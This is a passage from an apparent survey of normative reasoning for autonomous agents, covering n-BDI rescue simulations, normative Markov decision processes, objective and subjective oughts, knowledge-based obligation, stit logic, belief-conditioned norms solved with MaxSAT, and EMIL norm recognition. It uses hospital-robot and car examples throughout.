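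The n-BDI agents used their distance to the door to estimate their chance of surviving. They used the distance to nearby victims to estimate their chance of saving one, and treated that chance as 1 if they were already carrying somebody.

Before the comparison, the researchers chose both thresholds by trying a range of values, with 1,000 runs for each. The fixed-threshold agent did best with a limit of 0.31, and the n-BDI agent with a compliance threshold of 0.08.

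| Firefighter | Victim survival | Firefighter survival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normative | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed threshold | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The victim survival rate is the number of victims an agent rescued divided by the average number the non-normative agent rescued in the same kind of grid, so the non-normative agent scores almost 100% by construction. The researchers defined success as the product of the two survival rates, but some of the published success figures are about a percentage point lower than the product of the published rates.

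The empathetic agent beat the fixed-threshold agent by 3.62 percentage points, a relative gain of 5.73%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (66.76 ± 0.62 and 63.14 ± 1.14) do not overlap. The coward agent provides the clearest evidence for n-BDI because it saved more victims than the fixed-threshold agent and survived about as often. The brave agent saved nearly as many victims as the non-normative agent and survived more often, but its success was far below that of the fixed-threshold agent.

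### What the simulation tested

These results do not show that graded beliefs caused the improvement, because the n-BDI agents also had more information. They used the distances to the door and the victims, while the fixed-threshold agent considered only the flames around it. A programmer could give that agent a rule such as "leave when a third of the neighbouring squares are burning, unless a victim is within two squares". This rule involves no degrees of belief and might close a gap of 3.62 points.

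According to the published formulas, the n-BDI agents barely used the degree of risk. They calculated it as the fixed-threshold agent did, as the share of neighbouring squares in flames, but used it only to calculate relevance. Once the norm was active, an n-BDI agent decided whether to form a desire to leave by comparing its distances from the door and the victims. The experiment therefore seems to have compared an agent that based its decision on the nearby fire with agents that relied mostly on these distances.

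The agents also saw without error which neighbouring squares were burning. If half of them were, the agent recorded a 0.5 certainty that the rescue was risky, which measured the danger rather than any doubt about the flames. The simulation did not include uncertain perception, such as that of a courier that can't read a half-covered quarantine sign. The firefighters were uncertain about the future, however, since they could not know where the next fire would start.

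The brave agent's poor result may come partly from how the compliance threshold was tuned rather than from the agent's preferences. The researchers tuned the threshold with both desires set to 1, as they are for the empathetic agent. A brave agent is less willing to leave in the same situation, so it probably needed a lower threshold.

Its ranking also depends on defining success as the product of two percentages, which gives one firefighter's life as much weight as the lives of all the victims together. Suppose the average rates held in a building where the non-normative agent would rescue ten people. Counting the firefighter, the brave agent would save 10.4 lives on average, the non-normative agent 10.2, the empathetic agent 9.6 and the fixed-threshold agent 8.9. A fire service might still prefer the empathetic agent, because a firefighter who survives can go to the next fire, but the product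 doesn't show whether it should.

Criado and colleagues say the improvement was small because each rescue involved only one firefighter. They expect a larger difference with several, but did not test this. A more direct test of the architecture would give all the agents the same inputs, add errors to what they see, and compare an n-BDI agent with a copy that rounds every belief to 0 or 1.

### Normative Markov decision processes

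Another group of researchers handled uncertainty with standard probability theory. A Markov decision process lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A program uses these to compute a policy, which gives the best action in every state, taking into account both immediate and later rewards. A normative Markov decision process (NMDP) adds a set of norms and the probability that somebody detects a violation.

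Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) introduced normative Markov decision processes (NMDPs) for agents about to sign electronic contracts. The agent computes a policy under the contract's norms and sanctions, and works out the contract's value and the probability that following the policy would violate it. Their example was a simulated market for aerospace parts and services.

Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski described the basic mechanism two years earlier in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*. They start from a decision process without norms. For each norm the agent would consider violating, they add a copy of the process in which the sanction is in effect. If the probability of detection is *P*, a forbidden action moves the agent into the copy with probability *P* and leaves it in the original with probability 1 − *P*.

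Suppose the courier has an 0.8 chance of reaching the patient if it enters Ward 7, and a 0.4 chance of being caught. The process then has four outcomes:

| | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|
| Box delivered | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Box not delivered | 0.08 | 0.12 |

In the copy, the robot is out of service for a day and can make no deliveries. The program computes one policy for the original and the copy together, and the robot enters only if entering gives the higher expected reward. The designer does not have to make up a penalty such as 10 for the sanction, because the penalty follows from the deliveries the robot would lose. If the agent will not consider violating a norm, the program deletes the actions that the norm forbids, which in effect regiments the norm within the agent's own planning.

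Later versions attach norms to states instead of actions. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) defines a norm by its type, the states in which it applies, which of those states are obliged or forbidden, and a sanction, which can include a penalty and a forced move to another state. This definition covers accidental violations, which n-BDI leaves out. If the courier has a 0.05 chance of sliding into the ward when it tries to stop at the door, and a 0.5 chance of being fined 10 if it slides, the value of stopping falls from 4 to 3.75.

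In their simulation, ten self-interested agents travelled on a network of lanes, each with an obligatory direction of travel. One move in a hundred failed, leaving the agent where it was. The agents knew the probability of detection, which the researchers varied from 0.01 to 0.13. The enforcer's profit (income from penalties minus the cost of monitoring and sanctioning) was highest when it detected only 3% of violations. Fagundes and colleagues warn that at such a low rate the agents may break the rules so often that the norms no longer coordinate traffic.

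In *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016) measured how much an agent loses by following norms, using one type of agent that complies with norms and another that pursues its own interest. They varied the penalties and the chance of detection. A hospital could use the same method to estimate how many deliveries it would lose by requiring couriers to always obey the quarantine rule.

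A policy computed in this way can be poor if its probabilities are wrong. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, trained agents on a grid with a no-parking square, each with a different assumption about the chance of detection. Stopping there gave a reward of 0.5 if nobody noticed and −1 if somebody did. In the test, the true chance of detection was 0.5, so stopping lost 0.25 on average. An agent that had assumed 0.2 expected to gain 0.2 by stopping, and it would learn from the unexpected sanctions that it was wrong. An agent that had assumed 0.9 would not stop, so it would never find out how often violators were caught. If the true chance had been 0.1, it would have kept missing an average gain of 0.35.

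NMDPs and n-BDI relax different parts of the full-information assumption. An NMDP agent allows for acts that fail and violations that go undetected, but it normally knows which state it is in and which norms are in force. An n-BDI agent has degrees of certainty about its situation but assumes perfect enforcement. *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues) extends the probabilistic approach to teams whose members observe only part of the situation, and ranks violations by severity. In principle, this could represent doubt about both the quarantine and detection.

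### The cost of exact calculation

The probabilistic approach requires much more computation. An exact model of the rescue would need a separate state for every pattern of burning squares. A ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10³⁰, before counting the positions of the firefighter and the victims. An n-BDI agent calculates only a few products and averages at each step. Its formulas are hard to justify as probability theory, but a robot can apply them in any building.

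In *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues object to putting all norms into a single decision process, because the number of states grows rapidly as norms accumulate, and adding or removing one norm means recalculating the whole model. They propose a modular version in which the robot has one policy for its task without norms and another for each set of norms that can be active together. At each step, the robot looks up the policy for the norms that are currently active.

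Switching between policies can trap the robot in a loop. One policy may send it from the corridor to a ward door, where a different norm becomes active and that norm's policy sends it back. The modular system detects such loops and changes to a policy computed for both norms together. If all the norms can be active at once, it still needs the full model.

*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) compared the modular and full models on randomly generated problems. The time the full model needed grew exponentially with the number of norms. The modular model was orders of magnitude faster and earned only slightly less reward.

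To look up the right policy, the robot has to know which norms are active, and the modular system assumes that it can read this directly from the state. A courier that is 30% sure that the quarantine is in force would not know whether to use its policy for an open ward or a closed one.

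## Obligations that depend on what an agent knows or believes

Graded beliefs and Markov models change how a robot weighs the quarantine rule when it is unsure of the facts, but they do not settle what its duty is. Suppose Ward 7 is under quarantine, but the announcement never reached the courier robot and the door has no sign. If the robot drives in, either it unknowingly broke a duty to stay out or it had no such duty. Philosophers and logicians have developed both answers, and a designer has to choose between them when writing the norms.

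### What an agent ought to do given the facts and given its information

McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, discuss a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. All the doctor's evidence indicates that drug A will cure the patient and drug B will kill her, but in fact drug A will kill her. The doctor ought not to give drug A in light of all the facts, but ought to give it in light of the evidence. Many philosophers call the first an objective ought and the second a subjective ought. The uninformed courier objectively ought to stay out of Ward 7 but subjectively ought to deliver the box.

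The miners case shows that the subjective ought isn't always a best guess at the objective one, though it looks like one in these examples. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes the case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are stuck in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and there are enough sandbags to block only one.

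| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All saved | All drown |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All saved |
| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft loses five lives on average, while blocking neither loses one for certain. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither. But the rescuers know that this is not the best action given all the facts, since blocking the right shaft would save everyone. So when they judge that they ought to block neither, they can't be guessing at what they objectively ought to do, because they are sure that it is not to block neither.

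G. E. Moore suggested that we may say we ought to do something if it will probably turn out best. This doesn't help the rescuers, and Kolodny and MacFarlane think it is wrong anyway. Suppose a driver approaches a blind intersection. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best action given all the facts, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, speeding might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. Allan Gibbard explains that objective oughts reveal only how the options rank, whereas the subjective ought also depends on how much better or worse they are.

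The miners case also raises a problem for conditional norms. It seems true that the rescuers ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and ought to block shaft B if the miners are in B. The miners are in one shaft or the other, so by factual detachment the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. This contradicts the conclusion that they ought to block neither.

The simplest solution is to say that the conditionals use the objective "ought", while the conclusion that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft uses the subjective one. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this fails to make sense of advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A can tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A", and seems to be disagreeing with them rather than using "ought" in a different sense.

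Kolodny and MacFarlane add a case in which two senses of "ought" are not enough. An adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. If the rescuers block shaft A, exactly one miner will die wherever the miners are, while each of the other two options might drown all ten. The adviser will say that the rescuers ought to block shaft A, although this is not the best action given all the facts and the rescuers' own evidence supports blocking neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane keep a single sense of "ought" and give up modus ponens, the inference from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, as a generally valid rule, but they argue that most everyday uses of it remain safe. Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, surveys the wider literature on words like "ought".

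A robot's designer can draw a simpler lesson from the adviser's case: what an agent ought to do should be relative to a stated body of information. When the infection-control office tells the courier robot that Ward 7 has reopened, the robot can add this to its beliefs and work out its duties again, whether or not the office was disagreeing with it.

The ideal worlds of standard deontic logic can accommodate this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests ranking each world by the expected value of the act the person performs in it. If the shafts are equally likely, every world where the rescuers block a shaft has an expected value of five survivors, including those where they happen to choose correctly. The worlds where they block neither have an expected value of nine, so these are the best worlds, and the rescuers ought to block neither.

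### Knowledge-based obligation

A stricter proposal makes knowledge a precondition of obligation. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a physician, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma does not know he is ill, so she has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her.

In their model, a history is a sequence of events, and each agent sees only some of them. An agent can't distinguish two histories if it has seen the same events in both. Every complete history has a value, and an act *a* is good after a history *H* if all the best continuations of *H* include *a*. The definition of obligation is then:

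Agent *i* is obliged to do *a* after history *H* if and only if *a* is good after every history that *i* cannot distinguish from *H*.

In other words, the agent is obliged to do *a* if it knows that *a* is good. The act must also be one that only this agent can perform. The example uses these values:

| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does not treat Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

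Treating a healthy man scores less than leaving him alone because the offer would embarrass Uma. Before Ann speaks, Uma can't distinguish the histories in which Sam is ill from those in which he is well. Treatment is good only in the first group, so she has no obligation to treat him. Ann's message rules out the second group because the model assumes that Ann never lies.

If some histories contained false messages, Uma would gain no knowledge from the same words, so she would have no obligation. This standard is demanding for a hospital network, because a quarantine notice could not oblige a courier to do anything if there were any chance it was forged.

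A duty to inform also follows from the model. Ann knows that her father is ill and that Uma will treat him once she hears of it. In the best continuations Ann tells Uma, so Ann is obliged to tell her. By the same reasoning, a courier that sees quarantine tape on the door of Ward 7 ought to tell another courier that is heading there.

But the duty has to fall on a particular agent. If ten courier robots see a chemical spill and any of them could report it, all the best continuations include a report, but no single robot sends it in all of them, so no robot is obliged to send it. Pacuit and colleagues use this pattern to explain why neighbours reportedly witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without calling the police. A hospital can make sure one robot is obliged to report a spill by assigning the task to the nearest one.

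Under this definition, learning more can create an obligation but never cancel one, because it only rules out histories, and an act that is good in all the histories an agent considers possible is also good in all those that remain. Real duties can lapse, however, as when Uma is about to give a patient the usual drug and a nurse tells her that the patient is allergic to it. To cover such cases, Pacuit and colleagues define a default obligation, which depends only on the most plausible of the histories that fit what the agent has seen. The allergy is uncommon, so Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug until the nurse tells her about the allergy.

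Default obligation leads to Moore's mistake at the blind intersection. The most plausible histories contain no other car, so a driver in a hurry would have a default obligation to speed through. The strict definition avoids this, but it gives the rescuers no obligation in the miners case, because no act is good in both sets of histories. Worse, the model permits an act only if some best continuation includes it. Blocking neither shaft is never part of one, so the rescuers would know that they may not do it. Both definitions fail for the reason Gibbard identified, since Pacuit and colleagues use only the order of the values and not their sizes.

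Later work focuses on how obligations change as agents learn. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, by Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, presents a dynamic logic of conditional obligations that depend on knowledge.

### Epistemic oughts in stit logic

Stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", represents what agents bring about by their choices. It treats an action as the set of futures that can still happen if the agent performs it. Each future has a value. One action is at least as good as another if every future in the first is at least as good as every future in the second, and an action is optimal if no available action is strictly better. In the simplest version of John Horty's theory, an agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds in every future of every optimal action.

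In 2019 Horty published three puzzles that arise if one simply adds a knowledge operator to this objective ought. In each, a player bets on whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, or declines to bet. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in the payment for not betting.

| Payment for not betting | What the player objectively ought to do | The puzzle |
|---|---|---|
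| 5 | Bet | The player knows this, so the theory favours a risky bet |
| 10 | Bet correctly or decline | Declining is plainly sensible but not obligatory |
| 0 | Win | The player knows this but has no way to win knowingly |

In the first puzzle, for example, the optimal action is to bet on whichever side the coin shows. The player therefore objectively ought to bet, and can work this out without seeing the coin.

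Horty's solution uses action types, which *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) had added to the logic. Betting heads is one type of action, whether it wins or loses. His epistemic ought depends on how types compare across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. Declining is then obligatory when it pays 10, because it never does worse than either bet. The player has no obligation to bet when declining pays 5, and no obligation to win when it pays nothing.

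Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, proposed a version without the types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, then gave it a complete set of axioms. They complain that Horty's models prevent agents from knowing which action they are performing, and that action types make the logic hard to axiomatise. Their definition has two steps:

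1. Action *L*′ is subjectively at least as good as *L* if, in every situation the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, every outcome of *L*′ is at least as good as every outcome of *L*.
2. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ if every subjectively optimal action ensures φ in all those situations.

It follows that when an agent subjectively ought to do something, it knows that it ought to and can knowingly do it. Both properties suit a robot that has to act on its obligations.

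The results for the puzzles are almost the same as Horty's. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three actions as optimal when declining pays nothing. But by their own definition each bet beats declining, since it never pays less and sometimes pays more. The player therefore ought to bet one way or the other, but has no obligation to win.

The miners case has the same structure as the first puzzle, with 9 survivors in place of the payment of 5. Horty's ought and the subjective version both improve on the objective ought, because neither requires the rescuers to gamble on blocking one shaft. But no action is better than the others in every situation, so neither requires them to leave both shafts open. The courier faces the same difficulty at Ward 7. Entering was worth 6 if the ward was open and −4 if it was under quarantine, and handing the box to a nurse at the door was worth 4. Neither action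 is better in both cases, however likely the quarantine is.

Recommending one of them requires probabilities. A later logic by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) represents beliefs by probability measures and bases the ought on expected utility. The courier then ought to enter if the chance of quarantine is below 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected utility of entering falls to 6 − 10 × 0.2 = 4.

### Norms whose conditions refer to beliefs

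The logics above change the meaning of "ought", whereas Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic lets the designer refer to beliefs in the norms themselves. It combines a restricted form of minimal deontic logic, explicit conditional norms to which agents can apply factual detachment, and operators for what each agent believes.

Let B*c* mean that the agent believes *c*, meaning that *c* holds in every world the agent considers possible. Let B̂*c* mean that the agent considers *c* possible, meaning that it doesn't believe ¬*c*. An agent's beliefs may be false, but they are consistent, and the agent always knows what it does and doesn't believe.

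One example is an autonomous car that should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, unless there is a cyclist on its right. Let *r* mean that the car moves right and *c* that there is a cyclist on its right. A designer can write the prohibition as F(*r*|B*c*), which forbids moving right if the car believes there is a cyclist, or as F(*r*|B̂*c*), which forbids it if the car can't rule out a cyclist.

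| The car's belief | Under F(*r*\|B*c*) | Under F(*r*\|B̂*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cyclist | Forbidden to move right | Forbidden to move right |
| No belief either way | Not forbidden | Forbidden to move right |
| There is no cyclist | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

The two norms differ only when the car has no belief either way, but a car with a dirty camera is usually in that state. The hospital can likewise choose between forbidding couriers to enter a ward they believe is under quarantine and forbidding them to enter one they can't be sure is open. A courier that has received no message and seen no sign may go in under the first rule but must wait under the second.

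The logic also distinguishes being subject to a norm from believing that one is. If F(*r*|B̂*c*) holds and the car can't rule out a cyclist, the car is forbidden to move right. To believe that this is forbidden, the car must also believe the norm.

### Choosing the least weighted violation

A car may be unable to satisfy all its norms, so Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a positive weight. The agent chooses the available decision whose violated norms have the smallest total weight. This also handles contrary-to-duty obligations. A courier that enters Ward 7 and skips disinfection has a higher total than one that enters and disinfects, whatever the weights of the two norms.

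An agent that is unsure of the facts may not know a decision's total. For each decision, Engesser and Ciabattoni take the highest total across all situations compatible with the agent's beliefs. The subjectively optimal decision is the one for which this highest total is smallest. The objectively optimal decision has the smallest total given the actual facts.

In the first version of the car example, the norms refer to the facts. O(*r*|*e*), with weight 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching. F(*r*|*c*), with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching but has no belief about a cyclist.

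| Decision | If there is a cyclist | If there is no cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car's subjectively optimal decision is not to move, whatever is actually on its right. If there is a cyclist, this is also objectively optimal. If there isn't, the car could move right without violating any norm, so by not moving it holds up the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

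### When the objective and subjective optimum coincide

If every available decision is consistent with the facts and norms, locality and truthfulness together guarantee that the objective and subjective optima are the same. In a local problem, the condition of every norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs, the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm holds, and each norm concerns something that the agent either decides or has a definite belief about. The agent can then compute each decision's violations exactly, so its worst-case assessment covers only one case. Truthfulness means that the agent has no false beliefs about matters outside its control.

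Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the car's norms to make the problem local:

- O(*r*|B*e* ∧ ¬B̂*c*): move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching and can rule out a cyclist.
- F(*r*|B̂*c*): don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

Both norms now have weight 1. Suppose again that there is no cyclist and the car has no belief about one. Moving right violates the second norm and staying violates neither, so staying is optimal both objectively and subjectively. The conditions of the two norms can't both be true, so the car never has to rank one above the other.

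A local problem also has a simple translation into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. A MaxSAT problem contains hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses with weights. The solver looks for the solution that leaves the smallest total weight of soft clauses unsatisfied. The translation works as follows:

1. The available decisions become true-or-false variables, and any restriction on combining them becomes a set of hard clauses.
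2. For each norm *n*, the program writes a formula for the violation of *n* and replaces the agent's beliefs in it by "true" or "false".
3. It adds a variable *z*ₙ and a hard constraint that *z*ₙ is true exactly when that formula is.
4. It adds the soft clause ¬*z*ₙ, with the weight of the norm.

For the rewritten car example, the violation formula for the duty to yield reduces to "false", because the car can't rule out a cyclist. The formula for the prohibition reduces to *r*. The solver therefore sets *r* to false, with a penalty of zero. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation takes polynomial time and yields exactly the subjectively optimal decisions. If the beliefs are truthful, these are also the objectively optimal decisions. Solving the resulting problem can be slow, since MaxSAT is NP-hard. They have yet to implement the translation and test it on realistic cases. The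 translation also doesn't cover the first version of the car example, whose norms refer to the cyclist directly.

The agreement between the two optima is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only change is that the car's staying where it is no longer counts as a violation. The car still doesn't move, and the emergency vehicle doesn't get through any sooner.

The problem is clearer if there is a cyclist but the car is convinced that there isn't. The duty to yield then applies and the prohibition doesn't, so the car moves right and hits the cyclist. Its total is zero from both perspectives, because the norms mention only what the car believes, and the car is right about its own beliefs. In a local problem, false beliefs make the two totals differ only if they are about the norms themselves or the acts and states that the norms require or forbid. The theorem therefore guarantees that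 the agent calculates its violations correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the harm the norms were meant to prevent. A manufacturer would also need to keep the original, fact-based norms to judge how well the rewritten ones work.

### Worst-case and expected violation

The worst-case rule ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the car's sensors leave a 0.01 chance of a cyclist. With the original weights, the expected violation is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 for moving right and 1 for staying. Staying is fifty times as bad in expectation, but under the worst-case rule the car stays. It would stay even if the chance were one in a million, because it still couldn't rule out a cyclist, so under this rule a car whose sensors never give complete certainty would never make way for an ambulance.

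Engesser and Ciabattoni defend the rule in a footnote. They argue that assuming the best case would be unrealistic and that averaging over the compatible situations would be unjustified, since these need not be equally likely. This is a good reason not to average when the agent has no probabilities, but it doesn't justify ignoring the probabilities that an agent with graded beliefs would have.

The worst-case rule does solve the miners case, which the knowledge-based and stit logics could not. Let the designer forbid blocking the empty shaft, with a weight of 10 for the ten deaths, and forbid leaving both shafts open, with a weight of 1. Blocking either shaft has a worst case of 10 and blocking neither has a worst case of 1. But the answer stays the same when the rescuers have good evidence about where the miners are:

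| Method | Shafts equally likely | 95% chance of shaft A |
|---|---|---|
| Objective ought | Block the shaft the miners are in | Block the shaft the miners are in |
| Knowledge-based obligation | No obligation | No obligation |
| Subjective stit ought | No obligation | No obligation |
| Smallest worst-case violation | Block neither | Block neither |
| Smallest expected violation | Block neither | Block shaft A |

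If there is a 95% chance that the miners are in shaft A, blocking it loses half a life on average, while blocking neither shaft loses one. Blocking A loses fewer lives on average than blocking neither only when that chance is above 90%.

Expected violation needs more careful weights than the worst-case rule, under which any weight above 1 gives the same decision. In the car example, endangering a cyclist has a weight of 2, so moving right has the smaller expected violation whenever the chance of a cyclist is below 0.5. That weight is far too low, because a car that moved right with a 40% chance of hitting someone would be dangerous. If endangering a cyclist were 200 times as bad as failing to yield, moving at a 0.01 chance would have an expected violation of 2, compared with 1 for staying, and the car should stay. The example therefore shows that the worst-case rule can be far too cautious,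 but whether it is too cautious here depends on a weight that nobody chose with probabilities in mind.

A designer who wants to keep the simple logic could let the car assume there is no cyclist when the chance of one falls below a threshold. Each norm would need its own threshold for the reason Kolodny and MacFarlane give, since a chance small enough to ignore for a puddle may be too large for a collision.

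Thresholds also fit badly with the belief operator. In this logic, an agent that believes each of several things also believes all of them together. Suppose a courier passes 100 doors, each with an independent 0.01 chance that somebody is about to step out. With a threshold just above 0.01, the courier believes of each door that nobody will step out, so it must also believe that nobody will step out of any of them, even though the chance of that is only about 37%.

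### A duty to find out

When norms depend on an agent's beliefs, the agent can benefit from not looking. Under F(*r*|B*c*), a car that never checks its right side never believes that a cyclist is there, so it may always move right. The more cautious F(*r*|B̂*c*) prevents this, but the duty to yield then applies only if the car can rule out a cyclist. A car that never looks can't do so, and it can always block ambulances without violating either norm. Requiring truthfulness does not help, since it forbids false beliefs but does not require the car to have any beliefs about cyclists.

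People often refuse to accept ignorance as an excuse. In another example from Pacuit and colleagues, a hospital patient has a heart attack. Uma had no duty to a neighbour she didn't know was ill, but the hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it is obliged to be aware of the patient's condition at all times. Pacuit and colleagues do not formalise this duty, but they suggest the hospital should meet it by setting up procedures, with rewards and punishments for staff.

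Writing the duty as an obligation to know something leads to a paradox that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*, a bank is being robbed, and Jones, the guard, ought to know it. Nobody can know something false, so "Jones knows that the bank is being robbed" implies that the bank is being robbed. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory (inheritance), so the bank ought to be robbed. Likewise, if the courier ought to know that Ward 7 is under quarantine, then Ward 7 ought to be under quarantine.

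An obligation to know *whether* the ward is under quarantine avoids this result. The obligation is O(K*q* ∨ K¬*q*), where K stands for knowledge and *q* for the ward being under quarantine. All that follows about the ward is the trivial conclusion that it ought to be either under quarantine or not. But the obligation requires success, so a courier that reads the sign, queries the network and still can't tell has violated it.

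Engesser and Ciabattoni's language cannot express an obligation to hold a belief, so a designer using it would have to require an act of looking instead. Let *l* mean that the car checks its right side. The norm O(*l*|B*e*) then requires a check whenever the car believes an emergency vehicle is approaching. A car that believes this and skips the check violates the norm, even if it has no belief about cyclists. But a car can avoid this norm in the same way, by turning its microphones off, since it may then never come to believe that an emergency vehicle is near. At least one duty to look must therefore not depend on belief, such as a duty to keep the sensors running whenever the car is moving.

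The optimisation problem can't show why looking is useful, because it assumes that the car's decision doesn't affect its beliefs about the road. The car has to solve the problem twice, first to decide to look and then, after updating its beliefs, to decide whether to move. The designer also has to manually set the weight of the duty to look.

One way to estimate that weight is to calculate how much looking reduces the expected violation. Suppose the chance of a cyclist is 0.01 and endangering one has a weight of 200. Without looking, the car's best option is to stay, which has an expected violation of 1 because it fails to yield. If it looks first and the check is reliable, it stays only when there is a cyclist, so the expected violation is 0.01. Looking therefore reduces the expected violation by 0.99, almost the full weight of failing to yield. With the original weight of 2 for endangering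 a cyclist, the car would move without looking, at an expected violation of 0.02, and looking would reduce that by only 0.01.

The same calculation limits the duty, since at some point the burden of another check outweighs its benefit. A hospital could reasonably require courier robots to read the quarantine record just before they enter any ward, which takes a moment, but not to call the infection-control office at every door. A specific duty also makes it easier to assign blame. If a robot read the record and the entry was out of date, the robot fulfilled its duty, and the fault lies with whoever should have updated the record.

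## Finding out which norms are in force

A duty to read the quarantine record is useful only to a robot that knows the hospital has a quarantine rule. Most of the agents described so far get their norms from a designer, an authority or a panel of experts. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, give several reasons why a newcomer can't rely on being told the norms. Bandwidth may be limited, the norms may be implicit, agents may use different vocabularies, some informants may be malicious, and norms change.

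Suppose a replacement courier robot starts work in the hospital, and nobody has loaded the hospital's rules into it. It can still listen to what other agents say, watch what they do, and notice how bystanders react.

### A regularity need not be a norm

The new courier soon notices that no robot goes into Ward 7. There may be a rule against it, Ward 7 may have ordered nothing that day, or its door may have a raised sill that wheels can't cross. In the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), Tina Balke and colleagues use "habits" for patterns that arise only from an individual's dealings with its physical environment. Norms regulate dealings between individuals and exist by a kind of joint agreement.

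The distinction between a habit and a rule affects what the courier should do next. If a technician removes the sill, the habit has lost its basis and the courier can go in, but a rule would still apply.

The courier can't tell which of the three explanations is right by counting how often robots avoid the ward, since all three predict the same count. It needs evidence that somebody demands the behaviour. EMIL, a European project on how norms arise, is based on this idea. *Normal = Normative?* (Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues, 2009) describes norms as behaviours that spread because the corresponding commands and beliefs spread.

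### How EMIL agents recognise a norm

Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe the project's agent architecture, EMIL-A. The agent records each thing it sees or hears as a list of four items: the source, the action concerned, the type of input, and the observer. There are five types of input:

- Behaviour: a courier drives past Ward 7.
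- Assertion: "Couriers don't go into Ward 7."
- Request: "Could you stay out of Ward 7?"
- Deontic: "Couriers must not enter Ward 7."
- Normative valuation: "It is wrong for couriers to enter Ward 7."

Recognition then works as follows:

1. The agent checks whether the input matches a norm it already believes in. If so, it updates that norm's salience.
2. If the input is new and is a deontic or a valuation, the agent forms a candidate belief, such as "couriers must not enter Ward 7", and holds it in working memory.
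3. The agent now pays closer attention to behaviour, assertions and requests with the same content.
4. If the share of agents that comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief. The agent stores it in long-term memory, on what the designers call the normative board.
5. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate.

Suppose the threshold is 70%. A nurse tells the new courier robot that couriers must not enter Ward 7, and the robot then watches ten others reach the door. If eight drive past, it comes to believe that the norm exists. It would have learned nothing about norms from watching those eight without the nurse's remark, and it would soon have forgotten the remark if it hadn't seen them drive past.

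Cranefield and colleagues criticise EMIL for assuming that a newcomer already understands normative language. The objection is fair, because a robot that can't tell "must" from "does" never forms a candidate. They also say EMIL treats whichever behaviour is more common as the norm, but in the version above, frequency matters only after somebody has issued a command or a judgement.

The threshold creates other difficulties. If a visitor tells the robot to keep out of Ward 7 and the other couriers happen to have no deliveries there, the robot comes to believe in a norm that doesn't exist. The authority check in the 1998 model of norm acceptance would have prevented this. The robot can also miss a real rule that is widely broken. If most couriers exceed the corridor speed limit, it will never believe that the limit exists, even though the hospital may fine it for speeding. Ignoring an informal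 custom that hardly anybody follows may be right, since the custom has arguably lapsed, but the robot should still recognize a rule that an office has issued and enforces.

### What the EMIL simulations found

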